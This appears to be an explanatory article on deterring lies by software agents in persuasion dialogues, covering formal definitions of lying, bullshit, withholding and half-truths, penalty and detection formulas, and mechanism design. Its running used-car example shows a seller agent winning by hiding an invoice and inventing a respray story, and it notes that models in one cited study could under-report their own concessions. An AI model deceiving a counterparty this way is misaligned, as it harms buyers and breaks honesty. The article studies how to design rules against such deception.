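# Deterring lies in persuasion dialogues between agents: penalties, detection and the cost of a lie

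## Persuasion dialogues, lies and the task of the designer

A persuasion dialogue is an exchange in which one party tries to convince another of a claim. Lawyers hold such dialogues in court and salespeople hold them with customers, and since the early 1990s computer scientists have been writing rules that let software agents hold them too. A party that wants to win may do better with a false statement than a true one. The designer, who writes the rules, wants to make telling the truth the speaker's best option. Work on this problem draws on formal argumentation (the mathematical study of which arguments survive attack by others), the logic of belief, and mechanism design, the part of game theory concerned with writing rules for self-interested players.

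In a used car sale, for example, a seller agent acts for the car's owner and a buyer agent acts for a potential buyer. The seller agent tells the buyer agent that the car has never been in an accident, but a collision wrecked its left front door two years ago. A small garage fitted a new door for cash, and the repair isn't in the service record. The seller agent has the garage's invoice. The buyer agent knows none of this.

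### Moves, commitments and winning

The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types by their goal. In persuasion the parties try to resolve a difference of opinion, and in negotiation they try to settle a conflict of interest by making a deal. In information seeking one party learns something from another, in deliberation the parties decide what to do, and in inquiry they try to extend what they jointly know. A quarrel is a substitute for a physical fight. Real conversations mix these types. For example, buying a car is mostly negotiation, but it becomes persuasion when the buyer and seller disagree about a fact that affects the price.

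Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, reviewed the systems that regulate such exchanges and described the parts they share. Each system has a set of locutions, the kinds of move a participant can make, and a protocol that determines which moves are legal at each point. Effect rules determine how a move changes a participant's commitment store, the public record of what that participant has asserted and must defend or retract. An outcome rule determines who has won. Six locutions cover most of the literature. In the table, φ stands for any statement and S for a set of reasons.

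| Locution | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's commitment store | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim φ | asserts φ | adds φ | why φ, claim not-φ, concede φ |
| why φ | asks for grounds | none | φ since S, retract φ |
| φ since S | gives reasons S for φ | adds S, in some systems φ as well | why or concede, for any reason in S |
| concede φ | admits φ | adds φ | none |
| retract φ | withdraws φ | removes φ | none |
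| question φ | asks for the other party's view of φ | none | claim φ, claim not-φ, retract φ |

With these moves, the car dialogue might run as follows. The seller claims that the car has never been in an accident, and this claim enters the seller's commitment store. The buyer asks why, which commits the buyer to nothing but requires the seller to give a reason or retract the claim. The seller answers that the service record lists no crash repair. The buyer concedes this but offers a counterargument. The paint on the left front door is a slightly different shade from the rest, which suggests a new door and therefore a collision. The seller replies that a former owner had the door resprayed to cover a scratch from a car park. The seller thus accepts that the paint differs and denies only that the difference points to a collision. The buyer has no answer and concedes the opening claim.

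In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the dialogue ends there and the seller has won. The party that made the main claim wins if the other party concedes it, and loses if it retracts the claim. In other systems a third party decides the outcome, as in court, so a speaker can lose without retracting anything.

Every move in the exchange was legal, including the invented scratch. Prakken assumes no link between what a participant is committed to and what it believes, and gives the example of an accused person who defends their innocence in court while knowing they are guilty. Some systems, developed by researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool, include such a link. Under their rules, a "confident" agent may assert anything for which it can construct an argument. A "careful" agent may do so only if it can construct no stronger argument against the assertion, and a "thoughtful" agent needs an argument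 that survives all the counterarguments it knows. An outsider who sees only the moves cannot check whether an agent follows these rules, because compliance depends on the agent's private beliefs.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a debating platform on Prakken's scheme to test language models. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* reports 192 debates on the platform about British government policy. The debaters were 13 students and nine configurations of three older models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium), each arguing from an assigned left- or right-wing position. Crowdworkers who compared excerpts for persuasiveness ranked all nine model configurations above every student. In the ranking by formal wins, a student came first, the models finished between second and fourteenth with several students among them, and students took the last eight places.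 This second ranking calls for some caution because each model judged for itself whether it had conceded or retracted, so a model that under-reported its concessions and retractions would have gained an advantage. Neither ranking measures truthfulness, so a debater could do well on both with false premises if no opponent forced a retraction.

### Which arguments stand

A third party who gives the verdict needs a rule for weighing arguments against one another. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, supplied the rule that much of the later work builds on. Dung's argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, such as the three in the car dialogue, and a record of which argument defeats which, without their content.

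- A: The car has never been in an accident, since the service record lists no crash repair.
- B: The car has been in a collision, since the paint on one door does not match.
- C: The paint proves nothing, since a former owner had the door resprayed to cover a scratch.

B defeats A, and C defeats B. A is the seller's focal argument, the one it wants accepted. C is useful to the seller only for getting A accepted.

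A set of arguments defends an argument if, for each of the argument's defeaters, the set contains an argument that defeats it. The grounded extension is the set of arguments that a cautious judge accepts. We can find it by starting with the empty set and repeatedly replacing the current set with the set of arguments it defends, until nothing changes. The empty set defends only arguments with no defeaters, which here means C. The set {C} defends C and A, because A's only defeater is B and C defeats B. The set {A, C} defends only A and C, so it is the grounded extension. The judge accepts that the car has never been in an accident.

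Without C, the remark about a scratch, the result is reversed. The empty set then defends B, {B} defends nothing further, and A is rejected.

The judge is cautious and accepts neither argument in a stand-off. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably was one because he was a Quaker. The two arguments defeat each other, nothing else breaks the tie, and the grounded extension is empty. A seller who merely contradicts B would create the same kind of stand-off. To get A accepted, the seller needs an argument that defeats B and that the buyer cannot defeat in turn, and a well-chosen lie would meet both conditions.

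The seller could also lose by disclosing the garage's invoice, D, which defeats C by showing that the door was new and why. The grounded extension would then be {B, D}, and A would be rejected. The seller therefore wins by asserting C and withholding D, and only the assertion is a lie.

### Lies, bullshit, withholding and half-truths

Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* gives the shortest formulas for the first two kinds of dishonesty. A speaker lies if it utters φ and knows that φ is false: utters(φ) ∧ knows(¬φ). It bullshits, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, if it utters φ without knowing whether φ is true: utters(φ) ∧ ¬knows(φ) ∧ ¬knows(¬φ).

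Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, checked several formal definitions against the conditions that most philosophers accept, and criticised Caminada's definition of a lie for including neither a hearer nor an intention to deceive. The definition that met the conditions came from an earlier paper by Chiaki Sakama, Martin Caminada and co-authors. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A formal account of dishonesty*, later extended it into a family of definitions, which the next table restates in words.

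| Form | Definition | What the seller agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | says(φ) ∧ believes(¬φ) ∧ intends(hearer believes φ) | has the invoice, and says that the car has never been in an accident |
| Bullshit | says(φ) ∧ ¬believes(φ) ∧ ¬believes(¬φ) | has no history for the car, and says the same thing |
| Withholding | ¬says(φ) ∧ believes(φ) ∧ intends(hearer does not believe φ) | has the invoice, and leaves it out |
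| Half-truth | says(φ) ∧ believes(φ) ∧ intends(hearer believes φ) ∧ believes(¬δ) ∧ ¬says(¬δ) ∧ intends(hearer believes δ) | says truly that the service record is clean (φ), so that the buyer will infer that there was no crash (δ) |

The full formula for a half-truth also requires that the speaker expects φ to lead the hearer to believe δ and does not think the hearer already believes δ. A speaker can bullshit without intending to convince the hearer. Caminada's example is a financial adviser who would be equally happy to recommend the opposite, as long as the client thinks the adviser knows the subject.

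The categories overlap, which matters for penalties. Sakama and colleagues prove that whoever lies about φ also withholds the truth about φ, and that every half-truth involves withholding. The reverse does not hold, since a speaker can withhold without saying anything false. Withholding can still do as much damage as a lie, which Caminada attributes to how hearers reason. In classical logic, a hearer who lacks a premise only draws fewer conclusions. In everyday reasoning, people also draw conclusions that further facts would overturn. If told that Tweety is a bird but not that Tweety is a penguin, most people infer that Tweety can fly. The grounded extension behaves the same way, which is why leaving D out of the car dialogue changes the verdict.

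Sakama and colleagues also rank the four kinds of dishonesty in the order an agent should prefer them when they would achieve its goal: half-truths, withholding information, bullshit, and lies. The order is partly moral and partly based on punishment, which is lighter for the earlier options if someone finds out. If a designer penalizes only lies, a dishonest seller has a reason to switch to half-truths, which may mislead the buyer just as badly.

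### Belief, which no one else sees

Whether a statement is a lie depends on the speaker's belief and intention, not on the actual state of the car or the effect on the buyer. Caminada's use of "knows" hides this a little, because on the usual understanding one can know only what is true. Sakama and colleagues write "believes" instead, and accept that a speaker who says something it believes false has lied even if the statement happens to be true. Suppose the seller agent's files confuse this car with a wreck of the same model. If the car is in fact undamaged and the agent says that it has never crashed, the agent has lied even though its statement is true. Conversely, an agent that relies on a forged clean history says something false in good faith, and so does not lie. Heidenreich makes a similar point about an estate agent who wrongly believes that a flat has recently been renovated. A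 lie also does not have to deceive anyone. If the estate agent lies about the parquet to a customer who is a carpenter and sees through it, the agent has still lied.

A mechanic who finds the weld marks behind the door learns that the seller's statement was false, but not whether the seller knew it was. A designer who punishes lies therefore has to infer belief from outward signs, and will sometimes let a liar go or punish a speaker who was merely wrong.

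### Lying within a protocol built for honest speakers

A 2004 model by Sklar, Parsons and Davies suggests that the designer would achieve little by simply forbidding false assertion. *When is it okay to lie?* starts from a dialogue system in the Toulouse and Liverpool tradition, in which agents may assert only what they have reason to believe. A speaker with private beliefs Σ may assert φ only if Σ and the other party's commitment store, CS, together yield an acceptable argument for φ. After the assertion, φ joins the speaker's own commitments. The rule has a practical purpose, because any hearer may challenge any assertion and the speaker must then be able to show its grounds.

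To let an agent lie, Sklar and colleagues added a third store, J, holding the false statements needed to justify the agent's lies. The agent does not believe what is in J but keeps it ready to use as if it did. It may now assert φ when two conditions hold:

1. Σ and CS together yield an acceptable argument for not-φ.
2. Σ, CS and J together yield an acceptable argument for φ.

A lie must have exactly the same effect on the commitment stores as an honest assertion. The hearer sees which move the speaker makes, so a separate "lie" move would reveal the lie.

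For the seller agent, J contains the story about the scratch, ready for when the buyer brings up the paint. J may also contain only the lie, with nothing to support it, which Sklar and colleagues call a barefaced lie. A challenge can make J grow. If the buyer asks who did the respraying, the seller has to name a workshop, and if the buyer then wants to telephone the workshop, the seller has to add something more. Each addition becomes a public commitment that later true statements may contradict.

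The agent also has to remember whom it told what, so Sklar and colleagues give it a separate J for every hearer. A lie enters the relevant J when the agent tells it and leaves when the agent retracts it. Suppose the seller agent admits the collision to a trade dealer, who would have found it anyway, but denies it to a private buyer. Its J for the private buyer then contains the denial, while its J for the dealer is empty. The private buyer can discover the lie by comparing accounts with the dealer.

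These burdens are real, but they may not discourage a capable agent. Sklar and colleagues argue that finding a set of false reasons is in general no harder computationally than finding an acceptable argument for a truth, and that in a particular case it may be much easier, at least in the short run. They also describe honourable uses for the ability to lie, such as a teacher presenting a wrong answer so that the students will object to it. In their car-market example, the buyer has reason to lie, by understating what she can pay or hiding a weakness for small red sports cars. A designer who bans false assertions binds only the agents that choose to obey, and their moves look the same as those of other agents.

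### Making disclosure the best choice

If the designer cannot detect lies directly, they can only change how much agents gain by lying. Caminada uses the example of a financial adviser to show how strongly payment rules affect behaviour. An adviser paid on commission has a reason to lie or mislead in favour of whatever earns the most. Paying the adviser by the hour removes that reason but creates a reason to bullshit, because the client cannot judge the advice and real expertise is expensive to acquire.

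Rahwan and Larson (2009), in *Argumentation and Game Theory*, set out the general theory for agents that argue. Each agent has private information, called its type, which covers what it knows and what it wants. A strategy is a plan for what the agent will do in every situation it might face. The agents' strategies together produce an outcome, and each agent prefers some outcomes to others. A mechanism is the set of rules that set what agents may do and what outcome follows. In the car sale, the seller's type includes the invoice, and its strategy covers what to say first and how to answer each possible challenge. The outcome is the judge's verdict on the arguments, together with the sale and any penalty that follows.

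A strategy is dominant if no other strategy would give the agent a better result, whatever the other agents do. In symbols, s* is dominant for an agent of type θ if u(s*, t, θ) ≥ u(s, t, θ) for every alternative strategy s and every combination t of the other agents' strategies, where u measures how much the agent values the result. A mechanism is strategy-proof when telling the whole truth is dominant for every agent. Nash equilibrium is a weaker standard, in which each agent does as well as it can given what the others are actually doing. If honesty is only the best reply to a buyer who asks the right questions, a seller that can predict which buyers will not ask them has an incentive to lie to those buyers, whereas under a strategy-proof mechanism it would gain nothing by lying to them.

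Good rules for judging arguments do not by themselves make agents disclose all their arguments. Rahwan and Larson show this with a couple, Alice and Brian, choosing between the ballet, which Alice prefers, and a football match, which Brian prefers. Both would rather go to either than stay at home. Alice has an unanswerable argument against the football (she is too ill to be outdoors), and Brian has one against the ballet (his ex-wife will be there). If both disclose everything, the grounded extension rules out both outings and they stay at home. So if Alice mentions her illness, Brian does better to keep quiet about his ex-wife. The game has four equilibria in which neither party randomises, and in each of them Alice or Brian withholds at least one argument.

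According to the revelation principle, if any mechanism achieves a given result through dominant strategies, then so does one in which agents report their types and do best by reporting truthfully. In the proof, the new mechanism takes each honest report and plays, on the agent's behalf, the strategy that the agent would have chosen under the original mechanism. The designer can therefore consider only truthful mechanisms without missing any result that another mechanism could achieve.

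The outcome rule can depend only on what the participants say and any evidence that turns up afterwards. The designer can adjust how the judge treats arguments, and Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé have studied when the grounded extension makes truth-telling dominant. The designer can also penalise statements that are later treated as lies, and the size of the penalty must reflect what a lie would gain and how often someone recognises one. In either case, whatever history of the car the seller agent has on file, disclosing it must leave the seller at least as well off as saying anything else or saying nothing.

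## How large a penalty must be to make truth the better choice

A penalty makes lying unattractive when the seller can expect to lose at least as much from the lie as it brings in. Suppose the seller agent could admit the collision and sell at a lower price, leaving the car's owner 500 better off than not selling. Denying the collision would add 2,000 to the price, which is the gain G. The recognition probability p, the chance that the buyer finds out and can show that the seller lied, is 0.2. We can work out the penalty F from these figures.

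### The basic condition

The answer depends on what happens to the gain. Suppose that a recognised liar must hand back the extra 2,000 and pay F on top, while the sale itself stands at the honest price. The seller then has two options:

- Telling the truth is worth 500.
- Lying is worth 500 + G with probability 1 − p and 500 − F with probability p, which averages 500 + (1 − p)G − pF.

The 500 appears on both sides and cancels. Truth is at least as good as the lie when

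pF ≥ (1 − p)G, or equivalently F ≥ G(1 − p)/p.

In the example the lie brings in 0.8 × 2,000 = 1,600 on average, so F must be 1,600/0.2 = 8,000 to offset it. At exactly 8,000 the seller is indifferent, and a cautious designer would set the penalty a little higher. In general, the penalty has to be (1 − p)/p times the gain from an unrecognized lie. That fraction is the odds against recognition, which are four to one here.

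Sometimes the liar keeps the gain, for instance because the platform can fine a seller but cannot reopen a sale. Lying is then worth 500 + G − pF, the condition becomes pF ≥ G, and F rises to 10,000. Under both rules a recognised liar ends up 10,000 worse off than an unrecognised one, but under the first rule 2,000 of that is the returned gain. If the buyer can instead cancel the sale, the liar loses both the gain and the honest 500, and a penalty of 7,500 is enough. A designer therefore has to decide what happens to the sale before setting F.

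The gain G also differs from seller to seller. A strategy-proof mechanism has to work for all of them, so the designer must base the penalty on the largest G that any seller could make from the lie. Sellers with less to gain then face a heavier penalty than is needed to deter them.

This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice that people make if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. The expected utility of an offence is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the probability of punishment, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value the offender places on a given sum. Y appears in both terms, so the formula fits the case in which a liar keeps the gain even when punished. For someone who cares only about the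 average result, the formula reduces to Y − pf, so offending is worthwhile only if pf is less than Y.

The penalty needed to deter a lie depends on the owner's attitude to risk. A penalty below 8,000 would deter a risk-averse owner, who gives a small chance of a large loss more weight than its average. An owner who enjoys risk would need a larger penalty. Becker notes that judges commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and shows that in this model they can be right only if offenders like risk. The simple formula best fits a software agent programmed to maximise expected profit, because such an agent is risk-neutral.

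### How the penalty changes with the chance of recognition

The required penalty F is proportional to G, and it more than doubles when p halves. With p at 0.2, doubling G from 2,000 to 4,000 raises F from 8,000 to 16,000. With G at 2,000, halving p to 0.1 raises F from 8,000 to 18,000, while doubling p to 0.4 lowers it to 3,000. If a designer sets F at 8,000 in the belief that p is 0.2, but p is really 0.1, the liar makes an average profit of 0.9 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 8,000 = 1,000.

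Real chances of recognition can be much lower. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, report that the US tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995, and that the usual penalty was 20% of the tax underpaid. Even if every audit had uncovered the underpayment, the penalty required by the formula would have been about 58 times the tax. They calculate that a taxpayer who hid a dollar of tax could expect to pay back about two cents.

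The p in the formula is also the seller's estimate, since the seller chooses whether to lie. If sellers believe that buyers recognise one lie in ten, a penalty of 8,000 will not deter them, even if buyers recognise one in five. Polinsky and Shavell point out that better detection may therefore have little effect until people learn of it. A platform that has just hired better mechanics would benefit from publishing how many false histories they find.

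### When honest sellers are sometimes punished

So far only liars have paid. In practice a mechanic may take an old respray for crash repair, and an arbitrator may then treat an honest statement as a lie. Call the chance of this q, the false-accusation rate. An honest seller now expects 500 − qF, while the liar still expects 500 + (1 − p)G − pF. Truth is at least as good when

F ≥ (1 − p)G/(p − q).

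The denominator is p − q because a penalty deters lying only to the extent that a liar's expected penalty exceeds an honest seller's. If both were equally likely to be punished, no penalty would deter lying. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same result for fines in general. Acquitting the guilty and convicting the innocent both weaken deterrence, and a higher fine is needed to make up for either.

False accusations also set an upper limit on F. Honest sellers will not trade if they lose money on average, so qF can be at most 500. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, deterrence needs F to be at least 1,600/0.15, or about 10,667, but honest sellers stay only if F is at most 10,000, so no penalty meets both conditions. Some penalties are worse than none. At F = 10,200, an honest sale loses 10 on average and a dishonest one still earns 60, so only dishonest sellers keep trading.

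Better recognition solves the problem because the required penalty falls to 7,500 at p = 0.25. Honest sellers then lose 375 on average to false accusations and keep 125. The table shows the penalty at four values of p.

| p | F if the liar loses the gain | F if the liar keeps the gain | F if the liar loses the gain and q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18,000 | 20,000 | 36,000 |
| 0.2 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 10,667 |
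| 0.25 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.4 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3,429 |

In the last column, only the penalties at 0.25 and 0.4 are below the limit of 10,000.

More generally, let V be what an honest sale is worth to the seller. A workable penalty exists when

p/q ≥ 1 + (1 − p)G/V.

At p = 0.2 the right-hand side is 4.2, so the procedure must catch liars at least 4.2 times as often as it condemns honest sellers. With q = 0.05 the ratio is 4, which is slightly too low. Cutting q to 0.04 would also be enough, since deterrence would need a penalty of 10,000 and honest sellers would tolerate one of up to 12,500. But p and q tend to move together, because an arbitrator who demands stronger proof condemns fewer honest sellers but lets more liars go.

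A designer may be able to avoid part of this conflict by exempting full admissions from any penalty. In the formula, the seller of the crashed car still risks a false accusation after admitting the crash. With the exemption, admitting the crash is worth a certain 500, and F = 8,000 is again enough at p = 0.2. False accusations then penalize only owners of undamaged cars who truthfully deny a collision. At q = 0.05 these owners lose 400 on average, which they will accept if their sale is worth at least that much to them. The exemption has to be limited to full admissions, or a seller could admit to a new door and conceal a bent frame.

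### Deterring the lie and making good the harm

The best-known rule for setting fines is based on the harm to others, not the offender's gain. Polinsky and Shavell set the fine at h/p, the harm divided by the probability that the offender has to pay, so that the expected fine equals the harm. If one offender in five pays, the fine must be five times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell trace the formula to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit Becker with bringing it to prominence.

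Unlike the condition for truth-telling, this rule is meant to stop people from acting only when the harm exceeds their gain. On this view, a factory that saves 1,500 by releasing waste that does 1,000 of damage should release it and pay. Becker applies the same reasoning to monopolies, arguing that if fines equal the harm, companies will drop the restrictions on trade that do society more harm than they earn and keep any that do more good than harm. The designer of a truthful dialogue wants to stop lies even when the gain exceeds the harm, and to do so needs to know the gain, G. Compensating the buyer requires knowing the harm, H.

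H/p and G/p are equal when H = G, which is the case if the lie only moves 2,000 from the buyer to the seller. Both are then 10,000, and a liar who is caught can cover this by returning 2,000 to the buyer and paying a penalty of 8,000.

The harm and the gain differ when the lie destroys value or when some of the gain comes from a third party. If the repaired door later fails and the total harm is 3,000, the harm rule sets a penalty of 15,000. This is more than enough to deter the lie, but if honest sellers are wrongly penalized with probability q = 0.05, they would lose 750 on average and leave. If the harm is only 1,000, because half of the gain is a bonus from the owner for a quick sale, the harm rule sets a penalty of 5,000. A seller that keeps its gain when caught would then make an average profit of 1,000 by lying.

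A damage value attached to a statement can mean either the harm a lie causes or the penalty for telling it, and a penalty equal to the harm may not deter the lie. Suppose the designer estimates the harm of the false denial at 2,000 and sets the penalty at that amount. When the lie is detected, the penalty and the returned overpayment fully compensate the buyer. But the lie still earns 0.8 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 2,000 = 1,200 on average. To deter it, the designer must raise the penalty to account for the four lies in five that nobody detects. Becker uses this reasoning to justify US antitrust law's practice of awarding victims three times their damages. Under the harm rule, tripling is exactly right if one offender in three has to pay.

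The designer also has to decide who receives the penalty. If it all goes to the buyer who proves the lie, every buyer of a sound car could gain 8,000 by alleging one, and q is likely to rise. The designer can avoid this by paying the buyer only for the harm and sending the rest to the platform. The platform also has expenses, such as the arbitrator's time. Polinsky and Shavell show that a fine based on harm should also cover the cost of imposing it, because the offence caused that cost too.

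### Penalties that speakers cannot pay

Raising the fine costs the platform almost nothing, whereas raising p, the chance of detection, means paying for more inspections. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that, for offenders who care only about their average outcome, the cheapest policy combines the highest fine an offender can pay with a low chance of detection. Under this policy, a platform would inspect very few cars and bankrupt the liars it caught.

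Very large fines ruin honest sellers whom an arbitrator wrongly condemns. They can also lower p, the probability that a lie is punished. Becker observes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe, and offenders facing a severe punishment may work harder to avoid detection. Suppose the platform doubles the penalty from 8,000 to 16,000, and arbitrators respond by demanding so much proof that p falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The lie's expected profit then rises from zero to 0.9 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 16,000 = 200.

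Many sellers could not pay 8,000 in any case. If the most that the platform can collect is a deposit of 5,000, the designer has to solve the condition for p instead:

p ≥ G/(G + F).

If the penalty is capped at F = 5,000, buyers must recognise at least 28.6% of lies to make truth the better choice, or 40% if a liar who is caught keeps the gain. Below the relevant threshold, lying is the better choice however the designer divides up the 5,000. Deciding how to use a limited number of inspections under such a cap is a separate design problem.

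The cap is less of an obstacle if the owner who deployed the software agent can be charged too, since the owner has money and the agent may have none beyond its deposit. Polinsky and Shavell discuss the same problem with firms and their employees. If the law fines only an employee who cannot pay in full, the employee and the firm together escape part of the penalty, so the law should fine the firm, or at least charge it whatever the employee cannot pay. Under the same rule, the car's owner would have a reason to care how the seller agent is programmed.

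The necessary penalty is also smaller if it applies to the false statement itself, whether or not the statement leads to damage. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. A fine for using the tank needs to be only $1 million, while a fine that applies only after a rupture has to be $10 million. Similarly, if the platform acted against a liar only when the door later failed, and this happened in one case in ten, the chance of paying would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 and the necessary penalty would rise from 8,000 to 98,000.

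When fines fall short, societies turn to other punishments such as prison. The nearest equivalent for a trading agent is exclusion. In a review, Heidenreich found little work on how agents should react to lies they detect, but mentions ignoring a known liar in future encounters as one possible response. If each future honest sale is worth 500, losing six of them costs the seller 3,000. Together with the deposit of 5,000, this reaches the required 8,000, as long as the seller does not discount the future. Exclusion does not deter an owner with only one car to sell, or an agent that can register again under another name.

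### Large lies, small lies and several at once

A seller usually has more than one possible lie. Instead of denying the collision, the seller agent could say that the car had a light bump that scratched the door. Suppose this smaller lie would add 800 to the price and that buyers recognise it just as often. If both lies carry the same penalty, any seller that lies will choose the larger one, because the smaller lie earns less for the same expected penalty. With a penalty of 5,000 for each, the smaller lie loses 360 on average (640 − 1,000 = −360), but the flat denial still gains 600 (1,600 − 1,000 = 600).

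Economists use the term marginal deterrence for penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence, which gives people who will offend anyway a reason to do less harm. If the probability of detection is p = 0.2, a penalty of four times the gain is 3,200 for a small lie that gains 800 and 8,000 for a large lie that gains 2,000, and neither lie is profitable.

If the platform can collect no more than 5,000, the flat denial will earn 600 even at the maximum penalty. The small lie will be more attractive only if its penalty is below 200. Sellers of badly damaged cars will then tell the small lie instead of the large one, and buyers will at least learn that something happened to the door. But sellers whose cars had only a minor knock will now have a reason to play it down, when a penalty of 3,200 would have led them to tell the truth. Polinsky and Shavell find the same tension in their model,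 where it can be worth setting the fine for the lesser offence below the level that would otherwise be best.

The designer can also raise p for every lie at once, because a mechanic who inspects the whole car may find any of them. At p = 0.286, a penalty of 5,000 is enough to deter the flat denial, and 2,000 is enough to deter the smaller lie. The largest lie determines how good inspections need to be, and the smaller ones can have penalties well below the cap.

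A dialogue may also contain several lies, such as the denial, the story about the scratch and the name of an invented workshop. The supporting lies add no gain, but each may give the buyer another chance to catch the seller. If buyers recognise each of the three lies independently with probability 0.2, the chance that they recognise at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. A single penalty of about 2,100 for the whole dialogue would then be enough. If only the garage's invoice could expose the lies, the chance stays at 0.2 and the penalty at 8,000. Asking the seller for details therefore helps most when the buyer can check the answers against different sources.

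Lies on separate subjects bring separate gains. Suppose the seller also understates the mileage, which adds another 1,500, and one inspection would reveal both lies. If the penalty is a single 8,000 per dialogue, the second lie doesn't increase it, but raises the average profit from zero to 1,200. The designer should therefore set a penalty for each lie according to its own gain, here 8,000 for the first lie and 6,000 for the second. Supporting lies, such as the workshop's name, need no separate penalty as long as the one for the main lie is large enough.

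The rules should also let a liar retract, and a designer can encourage this by setting a lower penalty for retracting than for a lie that someone else exposes. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, offenders face a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection, so they expect to lose $100. Letting them report themselves and pay $99 gives them a reason to come forward and barely weakens deterrence. In the car sale, with F at 9,000, a liar that stays silent expects to end up 200 worse off than an honest seller, so it would accept any penalty below 200 for retracting, in addition to returning the gain. The offer has to expire before the inspection starts, because a seller that could wait until the mechanic had found the weld marks would lie every time and retract only when caught.

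### Random checks with fines

A platform can itself set the recognition probability, p, by checking a random sample of sales. If it inspects a quarter of the cars and each inspection has an 80% chance of exposing a false history, p is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, analyse a scheme of this kind for large groups. Each of n people reports some private information, such as a home address, and the mechanism uses the reports to make one decision for all of them, such as where to build a library. The mechanism is already approximately truthful, which means that nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by lying while the others are honest. The organiser then checks m people at random and fines anyone who lied an amount d. Lying no longer pays when

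(m/n)d ≥ ε.

This is the condition pF ≥ G again, with m/n as the chance of detection, d as the penalty and ε as the largest possible gain, which the liar keeps even when caught. The calculation assumes that a check always exposes a lie and never condemns an honest person.

Groups of people may also coordinate their lies. In a coalition of r people, one member's lie might benefit every member by up to ε, while only the liar risks the fine. The expected fine therefore has to be at least rε. In the paper's worked example, coalitions have up to ten members and the fine is 10,000ε, so the organiser needs to check only 10/10,000 of the participants, or 0.1%.

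Such a low rate is possible because ε is small. In a large group, one false report usually has little influence on the decision. Leung and Lui prove that, for several kinds of mechanism, the possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the group grows. They warn that without approximate truthfulness, the organiser may need more checks than it can carry out or a larger fine than it can enforce.

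In the car dialogue, the seller's denial directly changes the price of one car, so the seller gains 2,000 however many people use the platform. If the platform checked 0.1% of sales and liars who were caught kept the gain, the fine would have to be 2 million. Random checks would work much better for a price guide that averages reports from thousands of sellers. If a false report could earn a seller no more than 1 by shifting the guide price, the platform could check 1% of reports and fine liars 100.

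The checks Leung and Lui have in mind also compare a report with the facts, such as whether someone lives at the address they gave, so they catch honest mistakes as well as lies. Fining both simplifies enforcement, but it raises q and therefore the penalty needed to deter sellers from lying.

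## Rules for judging arguments that leave nothing to gain from lying

A penalty has to outweigh the gain G from a lie. If the judge would reach the same verdict with or without the lie, G is zero and the designer needs no penalty. Argumentation mechanism design studies when the rule for judging arguments can make G zero on its own.

*Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) started the field with a simple model. Each agent's private information is the set of arguments it can put forward. The agents submit arguments simultaneously to a judge, who pools them and works out the grounded extension, the set of arguments a cautious judge accepts. An agent is honest if it submits all of its arguments and no others, so it can be dishonest by hiding arguments or by inventing them.

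An agent can be honest in this sense and still say something false. Pan, Larson and Rahwan note in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* that an agent need not believe the arguments in its set. The seller agent's set includes the argument that the car has never been in an accident because the service record lists no crash repair. That premise is true, so the agent may submit the argument even though it knows the conclusion is false. The model requires only that it also submit the garage's invoice, and a false claim does little harm if the judge also sees everything that refutes it.

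### Winning by hiding an argument or inventing one

Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, applied the model in 2009 to agents that each have one focal argument and care about nothing else. Their first example has four arguments in a row, each defeating the next:

α1 → α2 → α3 → α4

Agent x holds α1 and α4 and wants the judge to accept α4. Agent y holds α2 and agent z holds α3. If all three submit everything, the judge accepts α1, because nothing defeats it, and rejects α2, which α1 defeats. It therefore accepts α3, which defeats α4, and x loses. If x holds back α1, the judge accepts α2, rejects α3 and accepts α4, so x wins.

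The car sale has the same structure if the platform also hears from a former owner.

- D (seller): The left front door is new, since a garage sent an invoice for it two years ago.
- C (former owner): The paint on that door proves nothing, since I had it resprayed to cover a scratch.
- B (buyer): The car has been in a collision, since the paint on one door does not match.
- A (seller): The car has never been in an accident, since the service record lists no crash repair.

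The former owner is sincere but out of date, because the scratched door is no longer on the car. D defeats C, C defeats B, and B defeats A. The seller therefore loses if it submits the invoice and wins if it does not.

Now suppose the platform cannot reach the former owner and nobody else has C. The seller can invent it. The table shows the judge's verdict on A for each set of arguments the seller might submit if the buyer submits B.

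| Seller submits | Former owner submits C | Nobody else has C |
|---|---|---|
| A and D (honest) | rejects A | rejects A |
| A (hides D) | accepts A | rejects A |
| A, C and D (invents C) | rejects A | rejects A |
| A and C (hides D and invents C) | accepts A | accepts A |

Without the former owner, the seller cannot win just by hiding the invoice, because B still stands. Nor can it win by inventing the scratch if it also submits the invoice that defeats it. A seller that hides the invoice and invents the scratch wins in either column. A dealer that took the car in part exchange and never received the invoice has no invoice to hide, so it can win by inventing C alone.

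### Two conditions that make honesty dominant

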